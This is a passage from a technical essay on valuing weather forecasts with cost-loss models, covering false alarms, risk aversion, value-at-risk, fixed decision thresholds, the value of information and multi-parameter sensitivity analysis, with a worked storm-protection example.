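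Roulston and Smith note that Britain's severe weather warning service used a threshold of 60 per cent for its early warnings, and that mistrust of false alarms might justify such a high figure. The simple case is weak support for this because it implies that a wolf comes half the time, while severe weather is rare. With a base rate of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.1, the default policy would be to guard the sheep constantly for $60, far less than the average $199 cost of relying on the boy. Roulston and Smith instead compare the warnings with never responding, and acknowledge that a better comparison would reduce the forecast's value.

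Their second version makes high probabilities rare and sets q = t^λ, where a larger λ means less tolerance of false alarms. Raising the threshold helps most when events are fairly common, protection is cheap and users are only slightly intolerant. With a ratio of 0.01 and λ near 0.2, raising it from 1 per cent to about 30 per cent cuts average costs by more than half. But for rare events and very intolerant users, the best threshold saves less than 5 per cent, because these users respond only when the event is almost certain and forecasters can seldom be that sure.

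Even a small loss of compliance can change the storm firm's best policy. Suppose protection costs $25,000 and the firm relies on tenants at the site to put it in place. With full compliance, warning them at 0.13 as well as at 0.60 raises the forecast's value from $11,900 to $13,140 a day. But the lower threshold raises the share of warnings that are false alarms from 40 to 71 per cent. If the extra false alarms reduce compliance by more than about 9 per cent, the firm is better off warning only at 0.60.

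The weak point of these calculations is how they assume false alarms affect people's compliance. Roulston and Smith call this relationship poorly understood. They add that people may copy their neighbours or react mainly to recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold would change over time. In *Assessing the Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*, Olivetti, Messori and colleagues compare weather forecasts for cities and include penalties for declining trust and for losses that build on one another. They find that the forecasts' value is highly sensitive to such assumptions.

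### Injuries, evacuation and trust in hurricane forecasts

*Assessing economic value of skilled tropical cyclone forecasts at sites* (Gulati, Sampson and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these effects in one model to estimate what hurricane forecasts are worth to US military bases. The bases prepare in stages, and each stage depends on the probability of 50-knot winds at the base within a certain time (Gulati and Sampson, 2024, *Comprehensive Economic Value of Skilled Tropical Cyclone Conditions of Readiness*). An earlier version of the model covered the economics of these stages, and the researchers extended it to injuries and other human factors.

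Florida International University (FIU), where Gulati works, reports the results in *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (2026). Using decades of hurricane data and accounting for storm strength and preparation, the researchers estimated the average cost of an injury at $133,066. A skilled forecast saves about $200,000 per storm at smaller bases and more than $70 million at larger ones, compared with a forecast that has no skill. These savings equal the dollar value as defined here only if using the unskilled forecast would cost the base as much as the default policy.

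The wider accounting changes both the cost, C, and the avoidable loss, A. Prevented injuries add to A and lower the threshold, while evacuation adds to C and raises it. At higher stages of readiness, a base may move people, ships and aircraft out of the storm's path, so cost and effectiveness rise together, as they do in the storm firm's three packages. The number of injuries prevented affects the result most at small bases. A saving of $200,000 is worth about one and a half injuries, so an error of one or two in the number prevented per storm could double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

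FIU also lists the long-term loss of public trust among the costs that the researchers counted. One simple way to include trust in the cost-loss model is to add a cost T to each false alarm and a cost M to each miss. Acting then pays on average when

p > (C + T)/(A + T + M)

For the storm firm, a T of $20,000 raises the threshold from 20.8 to 26.9 per cent if misses cost nothing in lost trust. If each miss costs $100,000 in lost trust, the threshold falls to 19.4 per cent. At the firm's base values, concern for trust is therefore a reason to warn less often only if a miss costs less than 3.8 times as much in lost trust as a false alarm. Above that ratio, it lowers the threshold and is a reason to warn more often.

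## When large losses matter more than average cost

A forecast can lower a user's average cost and still leave them at risk of a ruinous season. The storm firm saves $9,400 a day on average, but in some seasons several storms will hit on days with a low forecast. If one such season could bankrupt the firm, it may reasonably accept a higher average cost to make that season less likely.

Economists call this preference risk aversion. Elsibaie, Ayyub and colleagues (2023), in *Economic Decision Guide Software (EDGe$) with Loss Amplification and Risk Aversion*, give the example of a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing, an average of $50. The most risk-averse of their four hypothetical users would swap the toss for a guaranteed $25, and the least risk-averse would want $48.21. Adjusting for risk aversion hardly changed the results of their wildfire planning example, because the range of outcomes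 there was narrow, whereas storm losses vary much more.

Two measures describe this variation. The variance is the average squared difference between a cost and the mean cost, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in dollars. Value-at-risk is the cost that a user has a chosen probability of not exceeding. If the 99 per cent value-at-risk for a winter is $30,000, about one winter in a hundred will cost more than that, but value-at-risk does not measure how much more.

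### A month of warnings

Stephenson applies both measures to the total cost of n independent decisions, with full protection (e = 1). The average total is n times the average cost of following the forecast, which can be written as

n[sL − s(L − C)H + (1 − s)CF]

This is linear in H and F. One more percentage point of hits always saves the same amount, and one more point of false alarms always costs the same amount. The variance behaves differently. If w is the share of occasions with a warning and m = s(1 − H) is the share with a miss, the variance of the total is

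n[C²w(1 − w) + L²m(1 − m) − 2CLwm]

A perfect forecast gives the lowest average cost but not the lowest variance, because the number of events still varies from month to month. If the user always acts, the cost has no variance, since they pay C every time.

Stephenson's example is a 30-day month with a base rate of 1/30 and a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. The user can choose to act more readily, which raises both the hit rate, H, and the false alarm rate, F. The odds of a warning before an event, H/(1 − H), are always ten times the odds before a non-event, F/(1 − F). Average cost is lowest at F = 0.08, but the 99 per cent value-at-risk is lowest at F = 0.23. Stephenson estimates the value-at-risk by treating the monthly total as normally distributed.

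The table shows what these choices mean for a user with L = $10,000 and C = $1,000. The last column comes from the exact probability of each number of warnings and misses.

| Policy | Warnings a month | Average cost | Standard deviation | 99% value-at-risk, normal estimate | 99% value-at-risk, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | $10,000 | $9,830 | $32,900 | $40,000 |
| F = 0.08, H = 0.47 | 2.8 | $8,130 | $7,350 | $25,200 | $32,000 |
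| F = 0.23, H = 0.75 | 7.4 | $9,930 | $5,410 | $22,500 | $28,000 |
| Always act | 30 | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

Moving from F = 0.08 to F = 0.23 costs the user about $1,800 a month on average, but it lowers the cost of a one-in-a-hundred month by $2,700 on the normal estimate and by $4,000 on the exact figures. The forecast's average saving over never acting drops from $1,870 to about $70 a month, and its REV falls from 0.21 to 0.01. An analyst who looked only at REV would call the policy with F = 0.23 nearly worthless, although it reduces the exact value-at-risk from $40,000 to $28,000.

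The figure of 0.23 depends on the normal estimate, but the advice to warn more often does not. Stephenson describes the estimate as slightly low, because the distribution has a long tail of expensive months. The exact figures in the table are 22 to 27 per cent higher for the three policies with any variance. The exact value-at-risk also stays between $27,000 and $28,000 as F rises from 0.23 to 0.4, so a user could choose any false alarm rate in that range with little effect on value-at-risk, although the lower end is cheaper on average.

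### Rarer events

The conflict between lowering average cost and limiting large losses grows as events become rarer. Acting on a forecast costs less on average than never acting only if r is below the share of warnings that come true, sH/w, so the warning rate w must be below sH/r. Stephenson notes that forecasts of extremes typically catch a smaller share of events as the events become rarer. Once H is below r, acting on warnings can save money on average only if there are fewer warnings than events. Value-at-risk is lowest when warnings are more frequent, at a rate closer to that of the events.

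The 30-day example is not yet in this range. Warnings already outnumber events by almost three to one at F = 0.08 and by more than seven to one at F = 0.23.

Value-at-risk can also miss very rare disasters. If an event happens in fewer than one month in a hundred, a user who never acts will lose nothing in at least 99 per cent of months, so the exact 99 per cent value-at-risk is zero. A user worried about such an event needs to use a higher percentile, a longer period or the average cost of the worst cases.

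Stephenson's formulas assume that one day's outcome does not affect the next. Heatwaves and other hazards often last several days, which generally increases the variance of the total and makes that variance more important for extreme losses.

### Why one ratio is no longer enough

The unavoidable loss, (1 − e)L, cancels when average costs are compared but still affects the variance, so r alone is no longer enough to describe the user. The extension to partial protection below is derived from Stephenson's model and is not one of its published results.

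A user who always protects pays C on every occasion and a further (1 − e)L whenever the event comes. C is constant, so it adds no variance. The remaining cost is (1 − e)L with probability s and zero otherwise, which gives a variance per occasion of

s(1 − s)(1 − e)²L²

With full protection this is zero, as in Stephenson's model. With partial protection, two users can have the same A = eL but very different variances.

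Suppose a second firm faces the same storms and receives the same forecast. Protection also costs it $50,000 but prevents only 40 per cent of a $600,000 loss. Its avoidable loss is $240,000, the same as the first firm's, so both firms have an r of 0.208, an REV of 0.49 and a dollar value of $9,400 a day. The table gives their costs over a 100-day season, using the normal estimate for value-at-risk.

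| Policy | First firm (e = 0.6, L = $400,000): average | Standard deviation | 99% value-at-risk | Second firm (e = 0.4, L = $600,000): average | Standard deviation | 99% value-at-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never protect | $4.00m | $1.20m | $6.79m | $6.00m | $1.80m | $10.19m |
| Protect at 0.60 | $3.06m | $0.91m | $5.17m | $5.06m | $1.48m | $8.51m |
| Always protect | $6.60m | $0.48m | $7.72m | $8.60m | $1.08m | $11.11m |

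The forecast saves each firm $940,000 a season on average. If the first firm has reserves of $6 million, the forecast also reduces the cost of its one-in-a-hundred season enough for those reserves to cover it. The second firm's average costs are $2 million higher, but even with $2 million more in reserves, it could not cover its own one-in-a-hundred season, with or without the forecast. This difference between the firms does not show up in r, REV or dollar value.

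The length of the period also matters, because the average total cost grows in proportion to the number of days, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. If the first firm also protects when the storm probability is 0.13, its average cost rises by $3,760 a day but its costs vary less. On the normal estimate, this lowers the value-at-risk for periods of up to about 113 days and raises it for longer ones. A firm that can rebuild its reserves only once a year should therefore measure its risk over a year rather than a month.

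### How risk aversion moves the threshold

Value-at-risk applies to a whole season, but the firm still has to decide each morning whether to protect. Economists usually model such decisions with a utility function, which gives extra weight to large losses. The firm then chooses the action with the highest average utility instead of the one with the lowest average cost.

Cerdá Tena and Quiroga Gómez (2008), in *Cost-Loss Decision Models with Risk Aversion*, work this out for a farmer who can fully protect a harvest. They use an exponential utility function, in which a coefficient ρ measures risk aversion and stays the same however much money the farmer has. The farmer should act when the event probability exceeds

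[exp(ρC) − 1] / [exp(ρL) − 1]

This threshold is always below C/L, so a risk-averse farmer protects on some days when a risk-neutral one would not. The threshold also depends on the size of the loss. With a C/L of 0.5 and ρL equal to 0.5, the threshold is 0.438. If both cost and loss double, C/L is unchanged but the threshold falls to 0.378.

With partial protection, the same reasoning gives a threshold of

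[exp(ρC) − 1] / {exp(ρL) − 1 − exp(ρC)[exp(ρ(1 − e)L) − 1]}

Suppose both storm firms would pay up to about $230,000 to avoid an even chance of losing $400,000, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.0000015 per dollar. The first firm's threshold falls from 20.8 to 14.7 per cent, and the second's falls to 11.3 per cent. When the storm probability is 13 per cent, only the second firm should protect, although both have the same C, A and attitude to risk.

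Risk aversion does not always make a user readier to rely on a forecast. Cerdá Tena and Quiroga Gómez measure a forecast's quality by the correlation between its warnings and the events. They calculate the minimum quality at which it would change the farmer's decisions, for a C/L of 0.3:

- With a base rate of 0.2, the farmer would not protect without a forecast. As ρL rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the minimum quality falls from 0.111 to 0.015, because a cautious farmer needs little persuasion to protect.
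- With a base rate of 0.3, the farmer would protect by default. The minimum quality rises from about 0.03 to 0.29, because a cautious farmer needs a very reliable "no" before leaving the crop exposed. (The paper gives the base rate as 0.4, but its figures fit 0.3.)

Cerdá Tena and Quiroga Gómez also conclude that assuming risk neutrality underestimates the value of forecasts. Their evidence for this is weaker because they measure value in units of utility, which change with ρ. The heights of their value curves therefore can't be compared across levels of risk aversion, although their thresholds can.

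### Relative utility value

Dividing by the value of a perfect forecast removes the problem of units. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, do this with relative utility value (RUV), which replaces average costs in the REV formula with average utilities:

RUV = (utility with the forecast − utility with the baseline) / (utility with a perfect forecast − utility with the baseline)

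For each forecast, the user spends the amount on protection that maximises expected utility across all the possible outcomes. The analyst then calculates the utility of that spending given what happened, and averages the results over many forecasts. RUV equals REV if the user is risk-neutral, faces a yes/no decision with a fixed and fully avoidable loss, receives yes/no forecasts and uses the base rate as the baseline.

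Laugesen and colleagues tested the method on 30-day forecasts of flow in the Murray River at Biggara, Australia, issued at the start of each month from 1991 to 2012. They assumed that damage rises steeply at high flows, and they compared four levels of risk aversion. Risk aversion made little difference to RUV for a yes/no decision about the top 10 per cent of flows, a moderate difference when users chose among five levels of flow, and a large difference when highly risk-averse users could adjust their spending continuously.

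To find out why, Laugesen and colleagues fixed the cost-loss ratio at 0.2 and moved the threshold for a yes/no decision from very low to very high flows. Risk aversion had a negligible effect until the threshold reached about 70 cubic metres per second, roughly the top 2 per cent of flows. Above that, forecasts were more valuable to risk-averse users than to risk-neutral ones, and the difference grew as the threshold rose. On their damage curve, a flow at the top 10 per cent threshold does only about 2 per cent of the maximum damage, compared with 19 per cent at 70 cubic metres per second. The utility function is almost a straight line over small losses, so a risk-averse user behaves much like a risk-neutral one.

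The result supports using REV for frequent decisions with modest losses, but the evidence for extreme flows is limited. The study covers one location, and the first week of each forecast provides only 1,848 days, of which about 37 would be in the top 2 per cent. Laugesen and colleagues call for more work on sampling error in extreme events.

Their utility function also keeps risk aversion constant, and they treat each forecast separately. A firm that has lost most of its reserves by midwinter would probably become more cautious, which neither assumption allows for. To include such effects, a user has to specify more than C, e and L. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues acknowledge in *Software library to quantify the value of forecasts for decision-making* (2026) that RUV is harder to implement than REV and needs more inputs, and they provide software to make it easier to use.

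## Fixed rules, wrong parameters and the worth of better estimates

A firm that cares only about average cost still has to choose an action threshold before it knows C, e and L exactly. A sensitivity sweep with an adapted rule measures the forecast's value to a user who knows the new parameters and resets the threshold to match, while a sweep with a fixed rule measures its value to a user who set the threshold using wrong estimates and kept it. An analyst who confuses the two may report a forecast as valuable when the user's own rule would lose money.

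### The storm forecast under a fixed rule

On its base estimates, the storm firm should protect the site only when the storm probability is 0.60. Suppose it keeps that rule whatever the true parameters turn out to be. In the 50 per cent sweeps, which change one parameter at a time, this costs the firm very little. The forecast is still worth between $2,200 and $16,600 a day, and the fixed rule does as well as one adapted to the true parameters at every end point except the lowest protective cost.

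The fixed rule does much worse when several parameters are wrong at the same time. In the table, "low" and "high" mean 50 per cent below and above the base value, and any parameter not listed stays at its base value.

| True parameters | Value with fixed rule | Value with adapted rule | Cost of not adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| C low | $11,900 | $13,140 | $1,240 |
| e and L low | −$1,400 | $0 | $1,400 |
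| e and L high | $23,400 | $27,440 | $4,040 |
| C high, e and L low | −$3,900 | $0 | $3,900 |
| C low, e and L high | $900 | $9,940 | $9,040 |

When e and L are both low, protection prevents only $60,000 of damage. On each day with a storm probability of 0.60, the firm spends $50,000 to save an average of $36,000. These days are a tenth of the total, so the firm loses an average of $1,400 a day compared with never protecting, or $3,900 if protection costs $75,000 instead of $50,000. In both cases, the firm would be better off without the forecast, even though it is free and perfectly calibrated.

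The most expensive mistake happens where the fixed rule still has a positive value. When protection is cheap and both e and L are high, the firm should also protect on days with a storm probability of 0.13. By leaving the site exposed on those days, it gives up $9,040 a day and does only $900 better than it would by protecting every day. An analyst who looked only for negative values would miss this case. At the other six corners of the cube, the fixed rule is the best.

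A general formula gives the cost of a wrong threshold. If the firm uses a threshold t when the right one is r, it makes the wrong choice only on days when the forecast probability p lies between them. Each wrong choice costs |pA − C|, which equals A|p − r|. If f(p) is the share of days with forecast p, then

Cost of a wrong threshold = A × Σ f(p)|p − r|, summed over the values of p between r and t

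The storm forecast has no values between 0.13 and 0.60, so the firm can move its threshold anywhere in that gap at no cost. For a forecast with many values spread evenly around r with density g, the sum is approximately Ag(t − r)²/2, so doubling the error in the threshold quadruples the cost. If all probabilities from 0 to 1 were equally common, g would be 1. With the firm's avoidable loss, an error of five percentage points would then cost $300 a day, and an error of ten points would cost $1,200.

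### Potential value in published curves

Published value curves usually assume that each user acts at the best threshold for their own cost-loss ratio. One example is the potential value curve in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions*, which predicts whether ice will begin to form on South Korean expressways within the next three hours. For each of 49 ratios from 0.02 to 0.98, the researchers picked the best of 250 probability thresholds after seeing the outcomes, which a road authority cannot do.

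The study's figures for alerts show how much a preset threshold can matter. With the threshold set to catch 80 per cent of icing events, the model that used only roadside observations gave 3.96 false alarms per station per day. It makes 48 predictions a day, one every half hour, so F was 3.96/48, or about 8.3 per cent. Icing followed within three hours of only 0.88 per cent of predictions. Even if every one of those predictions had triggered an alert, at most 9.7 per cent of all alerts would have been correct. A road authority with a ratio of 0.125 would therefore lose money by gritting on every alert, although it might gain from the same model at a higher threshold.

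Adding data on the surrounding weather cut the false alarms to 1.50 a day and raised that ceiling to 22 per cent, so the same authority could benefit. These calculations treat each half-hourly alert as a separate trip, and an authority that gritted once for a run of alerts would do better. But the researchers chose the alert thresholds using the outcomes they were trying to predict, so an authority that had to choose its threshold before the winter could do worse.

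Richardson compared the two kinds of curve by plotting the value of the ECMWF ensemble's five-day forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain, first at preset thresholds of 20, 50 and 80 per cent and then at the best threshold for each user. Acting at 20 per cent suited users with a ratio of 0.2, but users with much higher ratios lost out. Far more of the range of users benefited when each had their own threshold than at any preset one. Richardson concludes that nobody can choose a suitable threshold without knowing the user's ratio. A public service that sends everyone the same yes/no warning therefore can't deliver the value shown on the second kind of curve.

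### The best rule for uncertain parameters

A firm that does not know C, e and L can still choose the rule with the lowest average cost. If the storm probability is p, protecting saves peL − C, and the average of this over everything the firm is unsure about is

pE[eL] − E[C]

The firm should therefore protect when p is above E[C]/E[eL]. This assumes that the firm is risk-neutral and that C, e and L do not vary with the forecast.

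The formula uses only the mean of C, so a firm that thinks protection is equally likely to cost $25,000 or $75,000 should act like one that is sure it costs $50,000. Uncertainty in e and L affects the threshold only through their covariance. If the eight corners are equally likely, E[C] is $50,000 and E[eL] is $240,000, so the best threshold is still 20.8 per cent.

The strongest defence of using central estimates is that no other single rule does better on average across all eight corners, even though the fixed rule loses money at one and does badly at another. Health economists have debated the same argument. Menzies (2010), in *Problems with Using Expected Value as the Sole Criterion*, describes studies which argue that average results are enough to choose a treatment, and that the spread matters only for deciding whether to do more research, but he disputes this. For the storm firm, risk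 aversion is one good reason to object to relying on averages alone.

The defence also requires the central estimates to be means. People often give the most typical value instead, and for storm damage this may be much lower than the mean. Suppose $400,000 is the firm's median loss and losses follow a lognormal distribution, a common skewed shape, with about one storm in six causing more than $1.09 million of damage. The mean loss is then about $659,000 and the threshold falls to 12.6 per cent, so the firm should also protect on days when the probability of a storm is 13 per cent.

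Averaging the ratio over the eight corners gives the wrong threshold, just as averaging it over storms did. The average of C/A is 0.37, but averaging A/C and inverting the result gives 0.16. Dividing the mean of C by the mean of A gives 0.208, as does inverting the ratio of mean A to mean C.

*Estimating CE ratios under second-order uncertainty* (Stinnett and Paltiel, 1997) addresses the equivalent choice for the ratio of a treatment's cost to its health benefit. It finds that averaging ratios is internally inconsistent and can lead to inefficient choices, and it recommends the ratio of means. *Addressing uncertainty in medical cost-effectiveness analysis* (Meltzer, 2001) also uses the ratio of expected costs to expected benefits, deriving it from the assumption that people maximise expected utility. *Economic evaluation under ambiguity and structural uncertainties* (Andrews) repeats the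 warning for analysts who average ratios from competing models.

A recommendation that stays the same across a wide sweep of parameter values is not necessarily the best one under uncertainty. In linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when costs and constraints are linear, analysts commonly feel safe with a plan that remains best over a large range of parameters, and otherwise test the alternative plans that the sweep produces. *Decision making under uncertainty* argues that this stability has little to do with which plan is best when the parameters are uncertain.

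Two of the storm firm's corners show how testing those alternatives can fail. Suppose the firm knows that the two cases are equally likely. In the favourable case, protection is cheap and e and L are both high, so the firm should protect at 0.13 and 0.60. In the unfavourable case, protection is expensive and e and L are both low, so it should never protect. Across the two cases, E[C] is $50,000 and E[eL] is $300,000, so the best threshold is 16.7 per cent and the firm should protect only at 0.60. This rule is not the best in either case, but it saves an average of $13,000 a day compared with never protecting. Protecting at 0.13 as well would save $10,800. An analyst who tested only the rules that were best in one case or the other would miss the rule with the highest average saving.

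### What a better estimate is worth

Before setting its rule, the firm could pay an engineer to measure effectiveness or ask contractors for binding quotes. The value of learning a parameter is the average saving if the firm knows it before choosing the rule, minus the average saving from the best rule without that knowledge. If θ is the parameter and S is the daily saving compared with never protecting, this is

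Value of learning θ = E[max E(S | θ)] − max E(S)

where each maximum is over the possible rules and the outer average is over the values θ might take. Decision analysts call it the expected value of perfect information. All the savings have to use the same comparison, here never protecting, because the default policy changes from one corner to another.

With the eight corners equally likely, the best rule without further knowledge saves $9,400 a day. If the firm learns that C is $75,000, it keeps that rule. If it learns that C is $25,000, the threshold falls to 10.4 per cent and it also protects at 0.13, which adds

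0.2 × (0.13 × $240,000 − $25,000) = $1,240 a day

The two costs are equally likely, so learning C is worth half of this, or $620 a day.

Learning only the effectiveness, e, is worth nothing, because the firm protects only at a forecast probability of 0.60 whether e is 0.3 (a threshold of 41.7 per cent) or 0.9 (13.9 per cent). Learning only the loss, L, is also worth nothing. But if the firm learns both, it may find that A is $60,000 and stop protecting, which saves $1,400 a day, or that A is $540,000 and start protecting at 0.13 as well, which saves $4,040 a day. Each of these outcomes has a one in four chance, so learning both values is worth $1,360 a day.

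Felli and Hazen (1999) point out in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* that the value of learning is the chance that the decision changes multiplied by the average gain when it does. The table gives both factors for the storm firm.

| What the firm learns | Chance that the rule changes | Average gain if it changes | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1/2 | $1,240 | $620 |
| e | 0 | – | $0 |
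| L | 0 | – | $0 |
| C and either e or L | 1/2 | $2,330 | $1,165 |
| e and L | 1/2 | $2,720 | $1,360 |
| C, e and L | 1/4 | $6,470 | about $1,618 |

The one-way sweeps ranked the parameters in the opposite order. The tornado bars for e and L were $14,400 long and the bar for C only $6,240, which would suggest measuring e or L first. But those bars show how much the forecast's value changes. Learning e would greatly improve the firm's estimate of how much the forecast saves without changing the days on which it protects.

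The ranking also depends on which decision is still open. Suppose the forecast costs $5,000 a day and the firm can decline to buy it. If the firm learns that e is 0.3, it can decline a forecast worth only $2,200 a day and save $2,800. Learning either e or L is then worth $1,400 a day, while learning C is still worth $620. For the purchase decision, the tornado diagram therefore ranks the parameters correctly. An analyst should settle which decision the study is meant to inform before ranking the parameters.

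### Sensitive parameters in a cancer decision

Medical researchers have the same problem when they choose what to study next. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, proposed the value of information as a measure of sensitivity. They objected that other measures considered only how likely a decision was to change, even though the gain from changing it was often small. They compared the measures on three published medical problems and concluded that the others can dramatically overstate sensitivity.

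Their 1999 article gives a detailed example, a 1987 study by Plante and colleagues of treatments for cancer of the pyriform sinus, part of the lower throat. The best treatment was surgery followed by radiation, which gave patients an average of 108 additional quality-adjusted weeks of life (weeks weighted by quality of life). Plante and colleagues varied the parameters one or two at a time and graphed how the best treatment depended on them. They judged the decision quite sensitive to how much the combined treatment increased disease-free survival, and somewhat sensitive to deaths from surgery, disease-free survival after surgery, and quality of life after surgery and after radiation.

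Felli and Hazen gave the uncertain parameters probability distributions based on the published ranges. They then estimated by simulation how much patients would gain if doctors knew the true values before choosing a treatment.

| What doctors learn | Gain as a share of 108 weeks | Gain in weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All the uncertain parameters | 5.62% | 6.1 |
| Disease-free survival and quality of life after radiation | 3.29% | 3.6 |
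| Disease-free survival after radiation, and deaths from surgery | 2.95% | 3.2 |
| Any one of the five parameters judged sensitive | Under 1.2% | Under 1.3 |

A better estimate was worth most for disease-free survival after radiation, which Plante and colleagues had not judged sensitive. This is weak evidence against conventional sweeps, because none of the original analyses that Felli and Hazen list varied that parameter. Stronger evidence is that better estimates of the five parameters Plante and colleagues did judge sensitive were worth little. Changing one of those parameters could alter the best treatment, but patients would gain little on average from switching.

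Felli and Hazen leave it to the decision-maker to judge whether such gains are small. A gain of one week per patient would add up to about 19 years of healthy life across 1,000 patients, which might justify a trial. The figures also depend on the distributions Felli and Hazen chose and on their assumption that the parameters are independent, although they doubt that this assumption would change their comparison.

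### Learning parameters together

Valuing parameters one at a time can miss interactions, just as one-way sweeps do. In the storm example, learning e or L alone is worth nothing, but learning both is worth $1,360 a day. A firm that chose which parameters to study by their individual values would drop both and spend its money on C. Records that gave only A, the product of e and L, would be enough to set the rule.

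The separate values can't be added even when they are positive. Learning C alone is worth $620 a day and learning A alone is worth $1,360, but learning both is worth $1,618, less than the sum of $1,980. Once the firm knows A, learning C adds only about $258 a day.

Links between the parameters can matter even more. Suppose the firm's uncertainty about e alone is unchanged, but e and L are always both low or both high. Learning e then also reveals L, and the value of learning e rises from zero to $2,720 a day. If instead one is always high when the other is low, A is $180,000 in every case, and learning either is worth nothing.

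The value of learning C also depends on this link between e and L. If e and L are always both low or both high, the average avoidable loss is $300,000, and learning C is worth $1,400 a day. An analyst who held e and L at their means while varying C would use an avoidable loss of $240,000 and value learning C at $620 a day. *Calculating Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information in Cost-Effectiveness Models* (Brennan, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2007) describes the correct calculation, which has two nested averages. For each value of C, the analyst finds the rule with the best average result over the parameters that remain unknown, then averages those best results over all values of C.

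*Identifying key parameters in cost-effectiveness analysis using value of information* finds that a generally recommended shortcut for estimating the value of information about a parameter can give biased answers. The shortcut uses the reduction in expected opportunity loss, where opportunity loss is the amount a decision-maker forgoes by not choosing the option that turns out to be best.

The storm firm's figures are probably too high because the eight corners put all the probability on extreme values. If C, e and L are independent and every value within their 50 per cent ranges is equally likely, learning C is worth about $77 a day, and learning e and L together is worth about $144. Learning e or L alone is still worth nothing. The order is the same, but the amounts are eight to nine times smaller.

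A difference this large could determine whether the firm commissions a study. Over a 100-day season, perfect knowledge of e and L would be worth $136,000 if only the corners were possible, but about $14,000 if all values in the ranges were equally likely. A real study would be worth less in either case, because it would leave some uncertainty. If it cost $50,000 and its results were useful for only one season, the firm should reject it under the second assumption and keep the rule based on its current estimates.

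## Methods for varying several parameters

For a firm that cares only about average cost, the easiest way to vary protective cost, effectiveness and loss together is to map the forecast's value with avoidable loss, A, on the horizontal axis and protective cost, C, on the vertical. Two axes are enough for all three parameters because effectiveness and loss affect the value only through their product, A.

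### A map of cost and avoidable loss

On the storm firm's map, four straight lines start at the point where A and C are both zero. Three of them are the lines C = pA for the forecast's three probabilities, because the firm protects at a probability p only if C is below pA. The fourth, C = 0.10A, is where the default policy switches between never protecting and always protecting.

| Region of the map | Without a forecast | With the forecast, protects at | Dollar value |
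|---|---|---|---|
| C above 0.60A | Never protects | No forecast | 0 |
| C from 0.13A to 0.60A | Never protects | 0.60 | 0.06A − 0.1C |
| C from 0.10A to 0.13A | Never protects | 0.13 or 0.60 | 0.086A − 0.3C |
| C from 0.02A to 0.10A | Always protects | 0.13 or 0.60 | 0.7C − 0.014A |
| C below 0.02A | Always protects | Every forecast | 0 |

The next table gives the forecast's value, in dollars a day, at points on the map. A dagger marks the points where the firm would protect every day if it had no forecast.

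| C | A = $60,000 | $120,000 | $180,000 | $240,000 | $360,000 | $540,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0 | 0 | 800 | 4,400 | 11,600 | 22,400 |
| $75,000 | 0 | 0 | 3,300 | 6,900 | 14,100 | 24,900 |
| $50,000 | 0 | 2,200 | 5,800 | 9,400 | 16,600 | 27,440† |
| $25,000 | 1,100 | 4,700 | 8,300 | 13,140 | 12,460† | 9,940† |
| $10,000 | 2,600 | 5,320† | 4,480† | 3,640† | 1,960† | 0† |

A contour joins points where the forecast has the same dollar value. The $5,000 contour looks like a V on its side, with its tip on the default line at A = $89,286 and C = $8,929. Its lower arm runs parallel to C = 0.02A, and its upper arm runs parallel to C = 0.60A after crossing C = 0.13A. If the supplier charges $5,000 a day, the firm should buy the forecast only if its values of A and C fall inside the V. At a protective cost of $50,000, this requires an avoidable loss of at least $166,667.

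REV depends only on the ratio C/A, so it is constant along any straight line from the origin. It is at least 0.5 between the lines C = 0.056A and C = 0.20A. The base case lies just outside this wedge, with a ratio of 0.208 and an REV of 0.49. The three protection packages all lie on the base-case line because their effectiveness rose in proportion to their cost.

The one-way sweeps form a small cross on the map. The sweep of C is a vertical line, and the sweeps of e and L are the same horizontal line. The full 50 per cent ranges cover a rectangle around the cross. The rectangle's top left corner lies in the region where the forecast is worthless, and its bottom right corner lies where costlier protection makes the forecast more valuable. If the firm has figures for several similar sites, it can also plot each site's average C and A to see whether the two rise together.

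Kozlova and Yeomans found a few diagrams of decision regions like this one among the real options studies they reviewed. They warn that analyzing two inputs at a time misses combinations of three or more, and that covering every pair soon becomes impractical. The storm map avoids the first problem by combining e and L, but this works only if the firm cares just about average cost. A risk-averse firm has to know e and L separately. A change in the forecast's quality or the base rate would also move the lines, so a firm that is also unsure of those figures needs a method that can handle more parameters.

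### Every combination of high and low

A factorial design runs the model at every combination of a few chosen levels of each parameter. With two levels for each of k parameters, it takes 2^k runs. The eight corners are a design of this kind, and they give each parameter's average effect. Raising e from 0.3 to 0.9 increases the forecast's value by an average of $8,435 over the four combinations of C and L. Raising L has the same average effect, while that of raising C is only $965.

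The same eight runs also measure the interactions. Raising e adds an average of $4,420 to the forecast's value when C is low and $12,450 when C is high.

Two-level designs miss anything that happens between the levels, such as the forecast's peak value of $30,240 at a cost of $54,000. Adding a middle level helps but raises the number of runs for three parameters from eight to 27. With ten parameters, the design needs 1,024 runs at two levels and 59,049 at three.

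### A second sweep from the opposite end

Emanuele Borgonovo's finite-change indices measure interactions between parameters with two one-way sweeps. The first sweep starts at one point, such as the base case, and changes each parameter alone. The second starts at a point where every parameter has changed and moves each one back alone. Together, the sweeps give a parameter's effect when it changes first and its effect when it changes last. Any difference between these two effects is due to interactions.

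The table applies the method to a move from the storm firm's base case to the corner most favourable to protection.

| Change | Effect on value if it comes first | Effect on value if it comes last | Due to interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C falls to $25,000 | +$3,740 | −$17,500 | −$21,240 |
| e rises to 0.9 | +$7,200 | −$2,520 | −$9,720 |
| L rises to $600,000 | +$7,200 | −$2,520 | −$9,720 |

Each change raises the forecast's value if made first and lowers it if made last. An analyst who saw only the first column would get the sign of each effect wrong for a firm that had already made the other two changes.

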